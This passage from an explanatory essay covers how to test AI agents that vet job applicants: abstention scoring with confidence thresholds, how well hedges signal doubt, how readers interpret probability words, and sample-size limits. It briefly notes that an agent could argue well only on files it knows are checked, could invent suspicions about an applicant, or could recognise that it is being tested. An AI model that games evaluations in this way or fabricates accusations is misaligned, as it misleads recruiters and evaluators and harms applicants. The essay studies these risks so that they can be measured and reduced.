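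Judging a short file about a bookkeeper should be easier than judging those long, technical reports, but the method would still be useful. Researchers could hide a few files with obvious answers among those recruiters label, and let the recruiters revise a label when an agent offers better evidence. The researchers would have to keep agents from accessing the obvious files, or an agent could learn to argue well about those and badly about the rest.

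### What an "undetermined" verdict should cost

Most tests of language models give an agent no reason to admit that it doesn't know. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine marked answers only as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know", so guessing could only raise an agent's score. Adding a search tool doesn't change this, because the agent still gains by guessing whenever the search fails.

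They propose stating a confidence threshold, t, in the instructions. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t ÷ (1 − t) points. If the agent's chance of being right is p, its expected score for answering is:

> p − (1 − p) × t ÷ (1 − t)

This is above zero only when p is greater than t, so an agent scores best by answering only when its confidence exceeds the threshold. A wrong answer loses 1 point at a threshold of 50%, 3 points at 75% and 9 points at 90%. (The paper prints a penalty of 2 for 75%, but its formula gives 3.) Some school and university entrance exams have used similar penalties to discourage guessing.

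Suppose three agents check 100 claims about past jobs. The evidence settles 40 of the claims, and half of the other 60 are true.

| Agent | Right | Wrong | Undetermined | Accuracy | Points at a 75% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses when the evidence runs out | 70 | 30 | 0 | 70% | −20 |
| Answers only the settled claims | 40 | 0 | 60 | 40% | 40 |
| Never commits itself | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0% | 0 |

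The guesser easily scores highest on accuracy alone. It comes last once the penalty is applied, and the careful agent scores higher than the one that answers "undetermined" about everybody. This addresses the earlier worry that an agent could avoid all risk by never giving a verdict.

The rule needs adjusting for rare traits, though. If only 3% of applicants are dishonest, an agent that clears everyone without searching is right 97% of the time, and at a 75% threshold it averages 0.88 points per person. The threshold for "no concern" therefore has to be higher than 97%. At 99%, each wrong clearance loses 99 points and the same agent loses about 2 points per person on average, so it has to find real evidence before clearing anyone.

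A company could also set different thresholds for the two verdicts. An employer might require 90% confidence for "concern", because the applicant may lose the job. A DNA seller might accept a lower threshold for "concern", because that verdict only leads to a phone call, but require at least 99% for clearance. Kalai and colleagues considered penalties based on real harm impractical for general tests, since the harm depends on the task and the users. This is less of a problem for a company testing an agent for one job, because it knows the task and the users.

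Researchers should run the same files at several confidence thresholds. As the threshold rises, the agent should answer fewer questions and get a larger share of its answers right. Kalai and colleagues call this behavioural calibration. The test doesn't require the agent to state a probability, which many reports to recruiters would leave out anyway.

Models don't always follow a threshold accurately. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* found that Google's Gemma 27B, if allowed to abstain, did so mainly when its confidence fell below about 39%. When given explicit thresholds, it gave its own confidence too little weight. A rise of one percentage point in confidence offset a rise of only about 0.66 points in the threshold.

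Training may help. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) says that earlier training methods gave models a single attitude to risk, and describes a way to train a model to adapt to whatever threshold the prompt states. If the method works for vetting, an employer and a DNA seller could use the same model with different instructions. Each would still need to test it on the kind of file it handles, because the abstention results described earlier varied so much between models and prompts.

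### When a caveat tells the reader nothing

An agent can hedge constantly and still be badly calibrated. *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (2026) gives an example from searches of scientific literature. AI systems had to say how closely existing papers matched a research question, and sometimes wrongly described a paper as a near match. Depending on the system, 58% to 90% of these errors appeared alongside a correct acknowledgement that the question was still open.

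A vetting report could easily do the same. "Public information is limited, but the applicant appears to have left her last job under a cloud" follows a sensible caveat with an accusation. A grader who looks only for signs of caution would score that sentence well.

A likelihood ratio can measure how informative a hedge is by comparing how often the hedge appears in wrong statements and in right ones. If an agent writes "may" in 95% of its wrong statements and 93% of its right ones, the ratio is about 1.02, and a recruiter should ignore the word. If the figures are 60% and 10%, the ratio is 6, and the word is a useful warning.

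Each phrase should also be equally reliable for people with full and thin records. Suppose statements containing "probably worked there" are true 90% of the time for people with full records and 55% for people with thin ones. A recruiter who has learned from the first group how far to trust the phrase will trust it too much for the second. A company could limit its agent to a few fixed phrases, such as "confirmed by the employer", "probably" and "could not confirm", and count how often each proves right in each group.

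Numbers would be more precise, but a number beside every statement would make a report hard to read. Kalai and colleagues joke about a model that is "1/365 certain" of someone's birthday. It would be enough to give numbers for the one or two claims on which the decision depends, along with the base rate. Without the base rate, a recruiter who reads "3%" beside only Moreira's name may not realise that the figure is the same for every applicant.

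### How readers take a hedge

Even a carefully chosen phrase can mislead if readers understand it differently from the writer. In 1951, US intelligence analysts wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, later asked his colleagues what odds they had meant. Their answers ranged from 20% to 80%, he recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), although they had all agreed on the wording.

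In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (2009), David Budescu, Stephen Broomell and Han-Hui Por tested how ordinary readers interpret phrases such as "very likely", which the climate panel defines by numerical ranges. Readers tended to choose less extreme numbers than the panel intended, even when they could look up the definitions. Their estimates were closer to the intended meaning when the sentence included the range. If recruiters read phrases the same way, "very unlikely to be an impostor" could suggest a much larger risk than the 1% or 2% the agent meant.

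Hedged accusations may be worse, because they can change how readers feel about a person even when they doubt the claim. In *Clear judgments based on unclear evidence*, Baum, Rabovsky and colleagues (2018) showed 32 people photographs of strangers while a recording described something each stranger had done. Some descriptions were neutral. Others were negative, and were either stated as fact, such as "He bullied his apprentice", or hedged with words like "allegedly" or "people say".

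The participants rated all the strangers about equally likeable beforehand. Afterwards, they liked those with negative descriptions much less, and the hedge made little difference. The same was true when the researchers asked them to judge each person using what they had heard. A second experiment replicated the result and found a similar pattern for praise.

The hedges did make people trust the statements less. A separate group of 38 people rated the trustworthiness of the negative statements on an 11-point scale, giving an average of 6.65 to those stated as fact and 5.70 to the hedged versions. The gap is small, so "allegedly" may be a weak signal of doubt. A clearer warning, such as "we found no evidence for this", might protect the person better.

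The experiment also differs from hiring in that participants heard each sentence several times, some of the acts were extremely serious, and nobody had to choose an employee. "Allegedly" also implies that somebody made an accusation, whereas an agent that writes "possible concealment" about Moreira may have invented the suspicion itself. The result is still a good reason not to assume that "possible" makes the phrase harmless.

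A company could check this with its own recruiters. It would give them the same CV, with one of these notes chosen at random:

- no note about an online search;
- "We could not confirm two of the three jobs from public sources."
- "We could not confirm two of the three jobs from public sources, which is common for bookkeepers."
- "Possible concealment: we could not confirm two of the three jobs from public sources."

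The last three notes report the same search result. If fewer recruiters shortlist the applicant after reading the last note than after reading the second, the words "possible concealment" have hurt her chances without giving recruiters any more information about her. Responses to the third note would show whether context reduces some of the harm. The company should also ask recruiters how likely they think it is that she lied, because they might consider it unlikely and still reject her.

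### How much a test can establish

Real outcomes are the best check on an agent's probabilities, but checking estimates of rare traits takes many people. Suppose a company hires 100 people with thin records and none turns out to be dishonest. If the true rate were 3%, this would happen about one time in 20. The company can't rule out a rate of 3%, so it can't tell whether one agent's estimate of 0.5% is more accurate than another's estimate of 3%. To bring the upper limit on the plausible rate down to 0.5%, it would need about 600 hires with none dishonest. Even if 3 of the 100 were dishonest, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.6% to 8.5%.

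Using invented people avoids this shortage but creates other problems. If a language model writes the files, they may reflect its assumptions about what an honest bookkeeper's record looks like, which would make them unusually easy for a related model to judge. A capable model may also recognise that it is being tested. Most importantly, the researchers have to decide how often honest people lack each record, and for many jobs nobody has measured that. The test can therefore show whether an agent reasons correctly from those figures, but not whether they are accurate.

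Ready-made files also leave out the effect of a live search, which may be large. In *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, OpenAI's Astra described a research question as open in 8% of its answers when it searched for papers itself, but in 30% when the researchers gave it the same papers. An agent that stays suitably uncertain when given a ready-made file on Moreira might become overconfident after an hour of searching for her. Researchers should therefore run some cases with both a ready-made file and a live search.

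Testers could also use real volunteers whose employers have confirmed their work history. They could delete pages from a private copy of a well-documented volunteer's record, which would keep the real names, formatting and gaps. But an engineer with most of her pages removed still differs from a bookkeeper who never had any, so the volunteers should include people whose records were thin from the start. Recruiters could find them through payroll firms or trade unions, since a web search would miss them.
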